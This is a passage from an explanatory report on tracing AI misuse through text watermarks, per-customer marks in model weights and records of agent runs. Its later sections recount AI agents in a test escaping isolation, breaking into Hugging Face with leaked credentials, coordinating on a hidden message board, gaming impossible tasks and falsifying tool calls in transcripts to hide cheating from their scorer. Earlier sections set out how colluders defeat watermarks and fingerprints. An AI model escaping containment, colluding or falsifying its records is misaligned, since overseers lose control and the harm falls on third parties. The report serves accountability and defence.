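Fifty tokens per block is also optimistic. Christ and colleagues put the entropy of realistic text at about one bit per word, so a block of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, contains about 37 bits. A block needs at least 128 bits, or about 170 tokens, for the chance of a false match to be as low as 1 in 2¹²⁸. At that length, even the 5,800 blocks in the last row of the table amount to about a million tokens.

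A single letter is too short to reach these lengths, but the combined output of a criminal business might be long enough. Investigators could combine long messages collected from many victims if they had reason to think the same few accounts were used to generate them all. The scheme might also work for a spam website with thousands of generated articles.

### Chat answers are not copies of a film

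A chatbot gives Ana and Ben different texts, so they can't find the marks by comparing their answers, as film leakers can by comparing copies. But they can reword a whole love letter and still deceive the victim, whereas film leakers have to keep the film's scenes.

The theorem covers colluders who paste long passages together, if enough blocks survive. It also covers the case where Ben gives Ana's text to his own account and asks for a continuation, and Ana then continues from there. Each account's output is marked, and adaptive robustness allows for prompts that contain earlier answers.

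The theorem mostly does not cover alternating sentences. A 20-word sentence has about 27 tokens, too few for a 50-token block. If every second sentence comes from Ben, his sentences break up Ana's blocks, which may no longer count as approximated. Tracing might still work in some cases, but the proof does not guarantee it.

The theorem also doesn't cover rewriting the whole mixture with an unmarked model, since hardly any of the original wording remains. But if Ana asks a watermarked chatbot to combine the two drafts, the new text carries the codeword of the account that made the request. The provider then has only one source to find, so mixing the drafts beforehand doesn't help the scammers.

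Christ and colleagues explain that no watermark can survive every attempt to remove it, because a capable enough attacker can write an unmarked text of the same quality.

### When separate keys are enough

For pasted passages, a provider could also give each user a separate key instead of using a fingerprinting code. If one long passage of Ana's survives, her key matches it, and Ben's passages elsewhere in the letter don't interfere. At an entropy rate of 0.5 nats per token, about 70 unedited tokens are in theory enough to identify one user among 1.2 billion. The fingerprinting code needs hundreds of thousands of tokens because each block contributes only one bit, even though the block is strong enough to be recognized on its own.

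Text also doesn't have the limit on versions that makes codes necessary for films. A passage with 37 bits of entropy has in effect about 137 billion (2³⁷) versions, so every customer could have a different one. This removes the main reason for spreading a user's identity over thousands of passages.

The code mainly saves computing time when the provider wants to know only whether its model wrote a text. If a text passes that test, the tracing algorithm still has to score every user, which takes 6.7 trillion additions for 1.2 billion users and 5,600 filled positions. A provider with separate keys could also get a quick first test by adding a second mark that all users share, as Fu and Russell proposed. It would then search through the individual keys only for texts that pass.

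Separate keys can also help with alternating sentences if the detector adds up evidence over the whole text instead of looking for complete blocks. In the one-round tournament, the right key gives 62.5% ones instead of 50%. If Ana wrote only half of the text, her key gives 56.25%. Her surplus of ones is half as large, so the text has to be four times as long to distinguish it from chance equally well. With c colluders who contribute equally, the required length grows with c², as it does in Tardos's code.

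To keep the risk of falsely accusing any of 1.2 billion users to one in a million, the threshold for an accusation has to be about eight standard deviations above chance. If Ana wrote the whole text, her score would reach that threshold half of the time after about 1,000 choices as free as the one between "overcast" and "grey". If she alternated with Ben, it would take about 4,000 choices, which fit in a text far shorter than a novel. With ten colluders, it would take about 100,000. These figures are for unedited text, and the protection that Cohen and colleagues prove does not apply, because the one-round tournament is not undetectable.

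### Tests on real text

Cohen and colleagues' scheme is theoretical, and the University of Chicago reports that the three researchers had not implemented it. Experiments with other watermarks have tested parts of the problem.

In *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied documents that mix unmarked text with passages generated under different keys, such as those of several users. They wanted to determine which key, if any, had produced each token. Their watermark gives each token a number between 0 and 1 for each key. The number is uniformly random under the wrong key and tends to be close to 1 under the right one.

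A single token is weak evidence even when there is only one possible key. On text from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, a test that wrongly flagged 5% of unmarked tokens caught 42% of marked ones. Each additional key makes it more likely that a wrong key scores higher than the right one. In a simplified calculation by Zhou and colleagues, the success rate when choosing among four keys is 26% of the rate when the right key is already known, and with 32 keys it is 3.4%.

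Neighboring tokens help identify the key behind each token, because they usually come from the same passage. Zhou and colleagues built a detector that uses this context. It identified the right key more often than the methods they compared it with, across different models, numbers of keys and amounts of word replacement. Labeling every token is harder than identifying the accounts behind a whole document, so a provider with a billion keys would first have to score the full text to find a few suspects. A detector like this could then help work out which suspect contributed each passage.

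These documents were mixtures, but nobody had arranged them to defeat the detector. In *Pin It on Anyone*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) tested deliberate collusion on text from four language models. They found that several accounts working together could often mislead the decoders of five other multi-bit watermarks. Those watermarks change the model's word probabilities in ways that users can detect, and they do not use fingerprinting codes, so the result does not contradict the theorem, but it does show that colluding accounts are a practical threat to simpler designs that write a user number into the text.

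## Can a leaked model copy be traced to the customer who received it?

Some customers run a model on their own hardware, for example to keep their data on site. The provider sends them the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model does, and has no logs of how they or anyone else uses the copy.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, who heads the French company Mistral, said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper computers. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had used the watermark to find the customer.

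To trace a leak, the provider has to put a different mark in each customer's copy before sending it out. The provider can hide the mark in the weights and look for it there if it obtains the leaked file. Or it can train the model to give an unusual response to a secret query, which works even if a thief keeps the file private and only lets people use the model through a website.

### Three different questions

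An investigator may want to know whose model was leaked, which customer received the leaked copy, or which copy produced a particular output. A method for answering one question may be useless for the others.

Ownership questions also arise with models that anyone may download. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025) describes a 2024 case in which the team behind Llama3-V built it from another group's open model without giving credit, then withdrew it after public criticism. A developer can use the same mark in every copy to prove ownership in such a case.

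*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) proposes a mark of this kind. The developer trains the model on 100 ordinary news texts. Later, the developer tests whether a suspect model assigns those exact texts a higher probability than slightly reworded versions, and compares the result with that of a second model trained on similar news. The mark survived further training well. With one of the two news collections, the test still recognized between 82% and 98% of the texts in 11 of 12 experiments, but only 15% in the remaining experiment. If every customer has the same mark, though, the developer can't use it to tell which of them leaked the model.

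### A secret query with a different response for each customer

*CLMTracing* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) hides a customer's identity in a code-writing model's responses to secret queries. Each query is a random string of capital letters, digits, lowercase letters, punctuation and spaces, in that order, followed by "MODELWATERMARK". The marked model responds with a meaningless word, such as "giwhabbfne". The queries can be the same for all customers, but each customer's copy has its own response. When the provider finds a suspicious service, it sends the queries and looks up the response in its customer list. Ten lowercase letters allow about 141 trillion responses, so an accidental match is practically impossible.

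The provider inserts the mark by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further, on fewer than 100 examples:

- Ten examples pair a secret query with the customer's response.
- Another 10 to 25 pair random strings that lack the pattern with the model's normal answers, so that it doesn't give the secret response to any odd-looking text.
- Fifty ordinary programming tasks help preserve the model's abilities.

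This training changes only 300 to 450 weights in each layer. Zhang and colleagues choose weights that change a lot when the model learns the mark but little when it is trained on ordinary programming. They also add noise to the model's internal calculations during training, so that the mark doesn't depend on the exact values of the weights. The marking does little damage to the model's performance. CodeLlama, one of the three models tested, solved 27.7% of the problems in a standard programming test on the first try after marking, compared with 28.7% before.

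A thief may fine-tune the stolen model, either to remove the mark or to adapt the model to a new job. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on about 23,000 and 33,000 programming examples. Afterwards, between 80% and 100% of the secret queries still worked. When they had picked the weights at random, the lowest figure was 50%. They count a single correct response as proof, so the provider could have identified the customer in all of these tests. Without the noise, however, one model with randomly picked weights lost the mark completely.

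The thief could also block queries that look like gibberish. Zhang and colleagues reply that programmers often paste in meaningless strings, such as passwords and memory addresses, so a coding service that blocked them would annoy its users. A chatbot for ordinary conversation could block them more easily. To avoid this problem, *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses queries that look like normal questions, paired with sensible but uncommon responses. An unmarked model gives the chosen response about 1.4% of the time on average, so the provider needs several matches. The provider may also be able to use each query only once, because a thief who learns of it can block it. Nasery and colleagues fitted 24,576 of these query-response pairs into Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, without making it noticeably worse.

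### A mark in the weights

If the thief posts the file itself, as happened with Mistral's model, the provider can examine the weights directly. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-Based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, mark the embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. For each customer, the provider chooses 50 rows and a secret order for the numbers in each of them. It then replaces a few numbers in each row, for example ten, so that

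A · w = 0

Here w is the row in its secret order, and A is a table of ten rows that the provider calculates from other weights in the model. This gives ten equations for ten unknown numbers. The provider scales the ten numbers down before storing them, so that they hardly affect the model, and scales them back up when it reads the mark.

Fine-tuning shifts the weights, so A · w is no longer exactly zero. The provider therefore compares each row's result with the results from many random orders, and counts the row as a match if its result is among the 20% closest to zero. With an innocent customer's key, about 10 of the 50 rows match by chance. Guo and colleagues require 30 matches for an accusation. If 80% of the rows match with the right key, the provider finds the right customer 99.96% of the time. With 100,000 customers, the chance that any wrong key reaches 30 matches is 0.007%. Guo and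 colleagues calculated both figures assuming the rows are independent.

In their experiments, fine-tuning on 100,000 examples left between 82% and 100% of the rows matching in Llama 3 8B, and between 76% and 82% in the smaller Gemma 2B. The worst result was 64%, in Gemma after only 10,000 examples. At that rate, the provider would fail to identify the customer about a quarter of the time. Quantising to 4 bits per weight, a strong form of the compression used on Mistral's leaked model, did not affect detection in two of the three models and reduced it to 84% in Gemma.

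To read this mark, the provider needs the weights of both the suspect model and its own original. If the suspect model is available only through a website, the provider would need a method like CLMTracing instead.

### A mark in every picture

Neither method can trace a scam message, because the message contains neither the model's weights nor a response to a secret query. A text watermark doesn't help either, because a customer who runs the software that picks the tokens can switch the watermark off.

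An image model's weights can themselves add the mark to the pictures it generates. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for models such as Stable Diffusion, which first create a compressed version of a picture and then use a decoder to turn it into pixels. The method adds a small module to the decoder, with settings calculated from the customer's 48-bit number. Every picture from that copy then contains the number, which a separate program can read. The provider trains the system once and can then make a copy for each new customer without further training.

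The program read about 99.6% of the bits correctly. Fei and colleagues attributed a picture to a customer only if at least 41 of the 48 bits matched, and they almost always identified the right customer among 10,000. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, the program still read more than 90% of the bits correctly, or about 43 of 48.

| Method | Whose model? | Whose copy? | Which copy made this output? | What the investigator needs |
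|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Han and Xing | Yes | No | No | The suspect model's token probabilities |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Responses to secret queries |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | The suspect's weights and the original |
| Fei and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for pictures | One picture |

### Customers who merge their copies

These answers assume that a leaked copy comes from one customer, but two customers could average the weights of their copies. The copies differ only in their identifying marks, so the average usually works as well as either one.

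Ana and Ben could also compare their copies to find where the marks are. Guo and colleagues try to prevent this by adding random noise to the unmarked rows. They averaged the copies of up to eight customers, and with one setting for Llama 3 8B they could still detect all eight. With other settings the limit was lower.

Averaging two model copies corrupted the 48-bit numbers in their pictures. In tests by Fei and colleagues, the number read from the merged model matched each customer's number at about 75% of the positions, and four earlier methods gave similar results. This would be expected if the merged model keeps the bits on which Ana and Ben agree and the rest come out at random. Two random numbers agree at about 24 of 48 positions, and Ana's number would match about half of the other 24 by chance, for a total of about 36, or 75%.

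Thirty-six matches are below the threshold of 41, and lowering the threshold would risk accusing innocent customers. A random number matches at 36 or more positions about once in 2,800 tries, so among 10,000 customers, three or four innocent ones would match at least as well as Ana. Collecting more pictures wouldn't help, because they all carry the same 48 bits.

For language models with secret queries, the evidence on merging is mixed. Zhang and colleagues list merging as a threat they have not solved. *OML* (2024), a paper on controlling models after release, calls simple merging a weak attack and reports that it has failed against copies with distinct marks. The paper also considers a stronger attack, in which customers run their copies side by side and return an answer only when all the copies agree. If Ana's and Ben's copies respond differently to a secret query, the user sees neither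 response.

To counter customers who compare their copies' responses, the provider can give some secret queries the same response in several copies. If Ana and Ben collude, a query that only their copies share still works because both copies give the same response, which points to both of them. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich and Salem (2024) have every pair of copies share at least two queries, which takes at least N(N − 1) queries for N copies. For 100 customers, that is 9,900 queries, with 198 in each copy. Identifying larger groups of colluders requires queries shared by larger groups of copies. *OML* proves that with enough queries a provider can identify the copies in such a group.

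These guarantees are of little use if modifying the model removes the marks. When Xu, Han and Xing tested Russinovich and Salem's method, fine-tuning removed every mark in all four models. Merging a marked model with a related unmarked one also greatly weakened the marks, even when the marked model made up 70% of the mixture.

### Copies that stop working when merged

In June 2026, Fei and colleagues published a method meant to make merging copies pointless. It rearranges the module in each customer's copy so that the copy works normally on its own but not when it is averaged with another.

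Suppose, for example, that part of a model multiplies a signal by 2 and then by 3, for a total of 6. The provider can change the two numbers in Ben's copy to −4 and −1.5, which also multiply to 6. If Ana's copy has the original numbers and the two customers average their copies, they get −1 and 0.75, so the merged copy multiplies the signal by −0.75 instead of 6. The module has 128 such channels. In each customer's copy, the provider puts them in a different secret order, rescales them and flips some of their signs, then makes matching changes in the next step to cancel the effect.

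Fei and colleagues measured picture quality with the FID score, which compares generated pictures with real ones. Lower scores are better. A single marked copy scored 24.0, close to the unmarked model's 23.3. A merge of two copies scored 79.5 with the rearrangement and 23.6 without it. Mixing 90% of one copy with 10% of another also badly damaged the pictures, as did three other ways of combining two copies. But the number in the damaged pictures matched each colluder's at only about 75% of the positions, so the provider still could not tell who had merged the copies.

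A fingerprinting code could in principle identify a colluder, but Fei and colleagues give two reasons for not using one. First, a model's mark may hold too few bits. This is a serious problem because, for 10,000 customers, two colluders and an error probability of one in a thousand, Tardos's formula requires 6,800 bits, and even Laarhoven and de Weger's shorter version needs about 1,500. Second, and more important in their view, a code identifies colluders only after they have made a working merged model. They still plan to test codes as a way of assigning customer numbers.

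Ana and Ben could defeat Fei and colleagues' defense by putting the channels back into a common order before merging their copies. Apart from the rearrangement, the first step of the module should have the same weights in every copy, so they could look for channels whose weights differ only in scale and sign. Guo and colleagues use a similar comparison to undo a thief's reshuffling before they read their mark. Fei and colleagues argue that restoring the order is infeasible because there are at least 128! × 2²⁵⁶ combinations of orders and signs, but that number applies only to blind guessing. They did not test an attack that compares weights.

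A single customer may be able to remove the mark without merging anything. The mark is only in the decoder, and the original decoder of Stable Diffusion 2, the main model in the tests, is public. Replacing the marked decoder with the public one should remove the mark without spoiling the pictures. A provider that keeps its original decoder private doesn't have this problem.

### Models that anyone can download

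When a company releases a model publicly, all users normally download the same file. If the developer has marked that file, the mark may help show that a service is running the model in breach of its license. But every copy contains the same mark, so nobody can tell from the weights or the outputs which recipient a copy came from.

A list of downloaders doesn't identify who produced a given output. Zhang and colleagues point out that Meta requires people to identify themselves before downloading its Llama models from Hugging Face. The resulting list shows only who obtained the model from that page. If a scammer's messages turn out to come from Llama, anyone on the list could have generated them, and so could anyone who got the file from somebody else.

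A developer could give each person on such a list a differently marked copy. For image models, the method of Fei and colleagues could do this without training for each new copy. But open licenses usually allow people to pass a model on, so a mark might lead to someone who had legally shared a copy with thousands of strangers. The same problem arises once a leaked model is public. The watermark in Mistral's file might identify the customer whose employee posted it, but it can't identify anyone who downloaded it afterwards.

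## Can a harmful action be traced to one agent run?

A person decides what to do with a chatbot's text, but an AI agent can act on its own output by sending an e-mail, running a command or calling another company's service. When the action does harm, the victim may have no text to examine. A company under attack, for example, sees network requests, the addresses they came from and the credentials they used.

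A text watermark rarely survives when an agent's output is turned into an action. Suppose an agent writes "I'll look up this customer's last order first" and then calls a lookup tool with the order number 4417. The software around the model passes on only the tool's name and the number. This drops the sentence, where the model could choose its words and so leave a watermark, and keeps the number, which the model had to write exactly. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that logs of agents' actions mostly leave out the sampled words too. A watermark can survive when the action itself contains text the model wrote, as when the romance scammer's agent sends whole love letters. An attack program may also consist of code that a model wrote, although code has little room for a watermark.

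### A record for every run

A provider with a good log can find the run without a watermark. For each run, the log would need to contain:

- a run identifier, which is a unique number for this execution
- the identifier of the parent run, if another agent started this one
- the account that pays for the run
- every tool call, with its inputs, its result and the time
- the credentials that the agent used for each call

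A victim could then report the time and content of a malicious request, and the provider could look for the tool call that sent it. If a subordinate agent made the call, the provider could follow the parent identifiers back to the run that received the user's instructions. But the provider can record only what passes through its own systems. When a customer runs the agent software, the provider sees the model's tool calls but not whether the customer's software carried them out.

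Outsiders can't search this log, so they need something in the request itself that identifies the run. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues for agent identifiers and activity logs. An identifier in plain text is easy to fake, but a digital signature can protect it. The provider signs each request with a private key, and the receiving website checks the signature with the matching public key. If the signed part includes a run number, the website can report that number and the provider can look up the run without telling the website who the customer is.

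In 2025 OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests with an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures. The signature lets a website check that a request came from ChatGPT's agent, but it doesn't identify the customer or run behind the request.

A missing signature proves little, since the request could come from a person, an ordinary program or an agent whose operator doesn't sign. The signing also has to happen outside the agent's control, because an agent that holds the key could leave the signature off or sign as another run. Gao and colleagues describe a similar weakness in signed logs, where a company that resells somebody else's agent as its own can remove the signature.

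### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's internal systems during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

Hugging Face did not know this when it announced the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The attacker had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible. It could not tell which model the agents used, and considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open model. If the model was open, there might have been no provider to ask.

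Hugging Face had unusually good evidence for a victim. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Much of the material came from the agents' own logs. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face retrieved these logs from an outside sandbox that the agents had used as a base, then matched them with its own records. Even with the logs, the company could describe what the agents did but did not know whose they were.

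The credentials in the requests belonged to people who weren't responsible for them. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could use them. An investigator relying on credentials alone would have wrongly suspected 14 users because they, or someone else, had exposed their password-like tokens. The credentials also couldn't be used to identify which run made a request, because any of the agents could use them.

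OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by agents in the cybersecurity test, but nothing yet connected that activity with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff examined a storage account the agents had used on another company's service and found Hugging Face credentials among its files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It also reported that it had found the same storage account and the hostname of an internal OpenAI server in its own investigation.

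The matching credentials were the weaker evidence, because some of those the agents used had been public and another attacker could have found them. OpenAI's report therefore says only that the match suggested the two companies might be investigating the same incident. An unrelated attacker is much less likely to have also used the same storage account and left traces of an OpenAI server. This evidence, which is ordinary in computer-crime investigations, identified OpenAI four days after Hugging Face's announcement, but it did not identify the agent run.

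### Counting the agents

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains how outside investigators started with the company and traced the runs. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which had launched tens of thousands of agents in the test. Many of these agents had found a way to leave one another messages in a shared storage system. METR received a copy of this improvised message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

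To find the runs behind the messages, OpenAI searched its transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning for the name of the storage area followed by "zz", the letters that began the agents' messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The figure of about 1,200 agents comes from this count.

OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected for signs of the intrusion. METR took 15 messages about the attack and found the agents that wrote only three of them in this set. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised the number to six. The first selection, which relied on obvious signs of an attack, had missed most of the agents discussing it.

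METR repeated the check with the larger set, drawing 100 messages at random and having an AI agent search for the tool call that wrote each one. The agent found the exact call for 93 messages and the probable run for six more. METR concluded that the runs in its set had written well over 95% of the messages. Even if all 99 matches are correct, the true share could be as low as about 95% because of sampling error.

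Some of the failures show how an action can lose its link to a run even when investigators have the provider's records. Two messages came from an agent that lost part of its transcript when its working environment reset. The agent later found the messages but had no record of sending them. Another message came from a background program more than three hours after its agent's transcript ended. METR found the tool call that had started the program but could not be sure whether the agent was still running when the program sent the message.

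An agent could post on the board without taking part in the attack, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript and flag entries in which an agent attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly helped, such as looking for exposed credentials. About 700 agents met this description. Because this count includes helpers, not all of them necessarily entered Hugging Face's systems.

The count also depends on the judgment of GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught its AI analysts making several errors and could not rule out that they had lied. People could check only a small part of the work, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free.

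A more serious weakness of the transcripts was that agents could falsify them. In about 7% of them, METR found falsified tool calls, where the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. The agents did this to hide their cheating from the program that scored the test. METR found only small, obvious experiments, and no successful changes to a transcript after the fact. Still, an agent that can alter its own record could also hide an attack or make it look like another run's work. The message board was a useful check because it separately recorded what the agents had sent.

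The transcripts also gave only an approximate start and end time, not the time of each action. METR therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between. In about 139,000 tests on actions with known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. An investigator could usually, but not always, use these estimates to find the part of the transcript that matches a request in a victim's log.

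### Names that agents gave themselves

The agents on the message board had no official identifiers, so they made up names. One called itself PHASEONE10841, after the task it was working on. METR was at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, but after tracing the messages, it found that each usually did.

But anyone on the board could use any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then posted public keys next to their names and signed their later messages, so that others could check the signatures with the keys. By the end of the day, 19 agents had posted keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of those on the board.

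This is close to what the proposals for signed requests call for, except that nobody certified who held each key. A valid signature showed that two messages came from the same keyholder, but not which run, model or account was behind them. An agent could also have used its first key to claim someone else's name. METR found one agent that appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. For an outsider to rely on such a scheme, the provider would have to issue the keys and record which run received each one.

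### Who wrote which passage?

Agents can also cause harm through text they write together. Suppose one agent researches a medical question, a second drafts the answer and a third edits it, and the published answer recommends a dangerous dose. If the logs are gone, investigators have only the text to work from.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a method for this situation called Implicit Execution Tracing, or IET. Each agent gets its own watermark key, which makes certain tokens slightly more likely in its passages. An auditor later calculates how well each token in the text fits each agent's key. If xⱼ(a) is the score of the j-th token under agent a's key, the average over a window of w tokens starting at position t is

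f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) / w

The agent with the highest average is the most likely author at that point. The auditor also tracks that agent's lead over the runner-up. Near a handover between agents, the window contains text by both and the lead shrinks. The auditor keeps a running total of the lead's deviations from its average, and places a boundary where the total is farthest from zero, if that distance passes a threshold. After finding all the boundaries this way, the auditor assigns each passage to the agent whose key fits it best.

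Nian and colleagues tested groups of four, five and six agents. The table shows the share of tokens each method assigned to the right agent when the agents worked in a chain, each passing its work to the next.

| Method | Four agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini, reading the text | 32.1% | 19.8% |
| Splitting the text at natural breaks | 60.6% | 44.8% |
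| Comparison with typical text by each agent | 75.0% | 72.9% |
| Watermark with one fixed green list per agent | 83.4% | 74.4% |
| Watermark with changing green lists | 81.6% | 79.1% |
| IET | 86.3% | 82.9% |

Across all nine combinations of group size and working arrangement, IET assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens correctly, two to seven points more than the better of the two older watermarks. So most of the benefit comes from giving each agent its own key, whichever watermark is used. Comparison with typical text also does surprisingly well for a method that needs no watermark. IET has a larger advantage in reconstructing which agent's text follows which, scoring at least 0.91 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while no other method scored above 0.84.

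Nian and colleagues also report how much the passages assigned to each agent overlap with those it wrote, but these scores need some caution. If agents write equal amounts and errors are spread evenly, IET's token accuracy of 82.9% implies an overlap of about 0.71, but its reported overlap is 0.84. The other methods' results fit the expected relationship well. IET's score is possible if its errors fall mostly on the agents that wrote the most, but token accuracy is the safer measure.

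With 1,200 keys, one for each agent on the message board, accuracy would probably be much lower than with six candidates, as Zhou and colleagues' calculation suggests. IET also assumes that the agents are "honest-but-instrumented", meaning that each applies its own mark and does not try to remove it or imitate another's. The auditor needs a register of all the keys. Nian and colleagues expect heavy rewriting to wear the mark away, and they leave deliberate removal and forgery outside their method's scope.

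Even a correct list of authors may not show which agent caused the harm. In the medical example, IET might show that the second agent wrote the dangerous dose, when that agent had only repeated a figure from the first. In another test, AI models read records of failed group tasks and tried to name the agent responsible. The best procedure was right 54% of the time with complete records, 4% without the agents' names, and 24% after IET had restored the names.

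### Marks in an agent's choices

If an agent's text is lost, its choice of actions can still carry a watermark. An agent that needs a weather forecast may have two equally good services to choose from, and a secret key can decide which one it uses, just as the key decides between "overcast" and "grey" in watermarked text.

Gao and colleagues' method, TRACE, does this without changing how often the agent picks each action. The key and the preceding records give every available action i a random-looking number uᵢ between 0 and 1. If the agent would choose that action with probability pᵢ, the software picks the action with the smallest value of

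−ln(uᵢ) / pᵢ

Suppose both weather services have a probability of one half, and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.4. Their values are then 0.21 and 1.83, so the agent uses the first service, which has the lower value. Someone with the key can recalculate the numbers later and check whether the agent's choices tend to have high numbers.

TRACE is meant for disputes with a reseller that stores the agent's log and edits it to hide where the agent came from. If the reseller deletes some records, the choices that follow intact records still carry the mark. But if it rewrites the records, the key no longer produces the same numbers. TRACE therefore adds a second mark by inserting a harmless extra record after some decisions. It selects those decisions using the key and their position in the log, so rewording the records doesn't affect the second mark.

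In tests, agents with the mark completed as many tasks as agents without it, while a cruder watermark that pushed agents toward certain actions lowered the completion rate by up to 8.1 percentage points. The mark in the agents' choices remained detectable after the researchers deleted 70% of the steps. A reseller that both deletes and rewrites enough of the log can defeat TRACE, but Gao and colleagues argue that such a log would no longer be good enough to sell or justify a bill.

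TRACE shows only whether a particular provider's agent produced the log. Identifying a single run is harder because agents make few free decisions that can be used for tracing. Gao and colleagues counted about 1.4 of these per task on ToolBench, a set of tasks that agents solve with online tools, and 23 to 25 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. Li and colleagues' formula for text suggests that picking out one of 1,200 runs with a one-in-a-million risk of a false accusation would take 20.9 nats, or about 30 choices between two equally likely actions. A typical ToolBench task provides about a twentieth of that. Investigators can combine many short tasks to prove that a reseller uses a certain agent, but not to identify the single run that caused the harm. This limit matters less for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since some of them ran for days.

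In *Is This Your Agent?* (October 2026), Zhong, Cheng and colleagues watermark an agent with an identity number without changing its choice of actions. They mark the sentence that the agent writes to explain each tool call. They trained two versions of a model to phrase the same explanation slightly differently. Each bit of the identity number takes two tool calls. To encode a 0, the first version writes the first sentence and the second version writes the next. The order is reversed for a 1. To read the bit, a separate program judges which of the two sentences is more typical of the second version. Comparing neighboring sentences helps because an agent's style drifts as its memory and instructions change, and the drift affects both sentences about equally.

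The method read 98.5% of the bits correctly, and 95.2% after attempts to damage the mark. Telling 1,200 runs apart takes 11 bits, which require 22 tool calls. If the errors are independent, all 11 bits would be read correctly about 85% of the time without an attack and 58% with one. Adding check bits would require a longer run.

These marks would not have helped Hugging Face on 16 July if it had seen only the incoming requests. TRACE needs the agent's log and the list of actions it could have chosen, and Zhong and colleagues' method needs the explanatory sentences. Both also depend on software that applies the mark faithfully. If an agent or its operator can bypass that software, a missing mark does not show who acted.

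### Is joint work collusion?

The 700 agents colluded in the everyday sense, because they pooled their discoveries to do something none of them was supposed to do. Collusion has a narrower meaning in traitor tracing, where the colluders combine differently marked copies and the investigator has only the mixture.

At Hugging Face, each command still came from one run or from a program that a run had started, so an investigator with reliable logs can look up every participant instead of decoding a mixture with a fingerprinting code. Such a code would also be impractical at this scale. For 700 colluders among 1,200 agents and an error probability of one in a thousand, Tardos's formula requires a code 686 million positions long.

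The comparison works better when several agents contribute to one document or program and the logs are missing. Even then, a watermark may lead to an agent that had no part in the harm, just as it could lead to Eva when Ana borrowed her paragraph. On the message board, agents exchanged several thousand files. If one agent posts a harmless program and another builds it into an attack, the attack code may contain the first agent's watermark.

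Agents can also share responsibility through messages that leave no trace in the harmful action itself. In METR's account of the attack, PHASEONE10841 first asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. An agent called 38148c found some and later discovered a first way to read data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent repeated the method and posted it, another set up a place on the board to organize the work, and JAN183411 got much deeper access and became one of the coordinators. Tracing the most damaging tool call would identify only one of these agents.

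A record of each run's parent would not show which agent assigned the work. OpenAI's test had started these agents in parallel, so none was another's parent, but some gave others assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received work originating with the same organizer, which was not a main coordinator of the attack. To find these links, METR had to match the messages one agent wrote with those another read and acted on. A useful run record therefore has to include what the agent read as well as what it did.

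How precisely an investigator needs to trace an action depends on the purpose. OpenAI needed to know which model the agents used in order to stop them. About 95% of the agents in the attack used the unreleased research model, and OpenAI had shut down that model family's workloads by 23 July. METR needed individual transcripts to understand why the agents attacked. The transcripts showed that many agents had started looking for ways to cheat because their tasks were impossible.

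California sued OpenAI on 16 November, naming the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the case as being about the company's alleged failure to stop its agents and its statements to the public. Given that focus, and because all the agents were OpenAI's, the court may never have to decide which agent did what.

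That would be harder to avoid if the agents had belonged to different customers or companies. One customer's agent might have found the credentials, another's might have used them, and each provider's log would show only half of the exchange.

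## Does finding the account find the person responsible?

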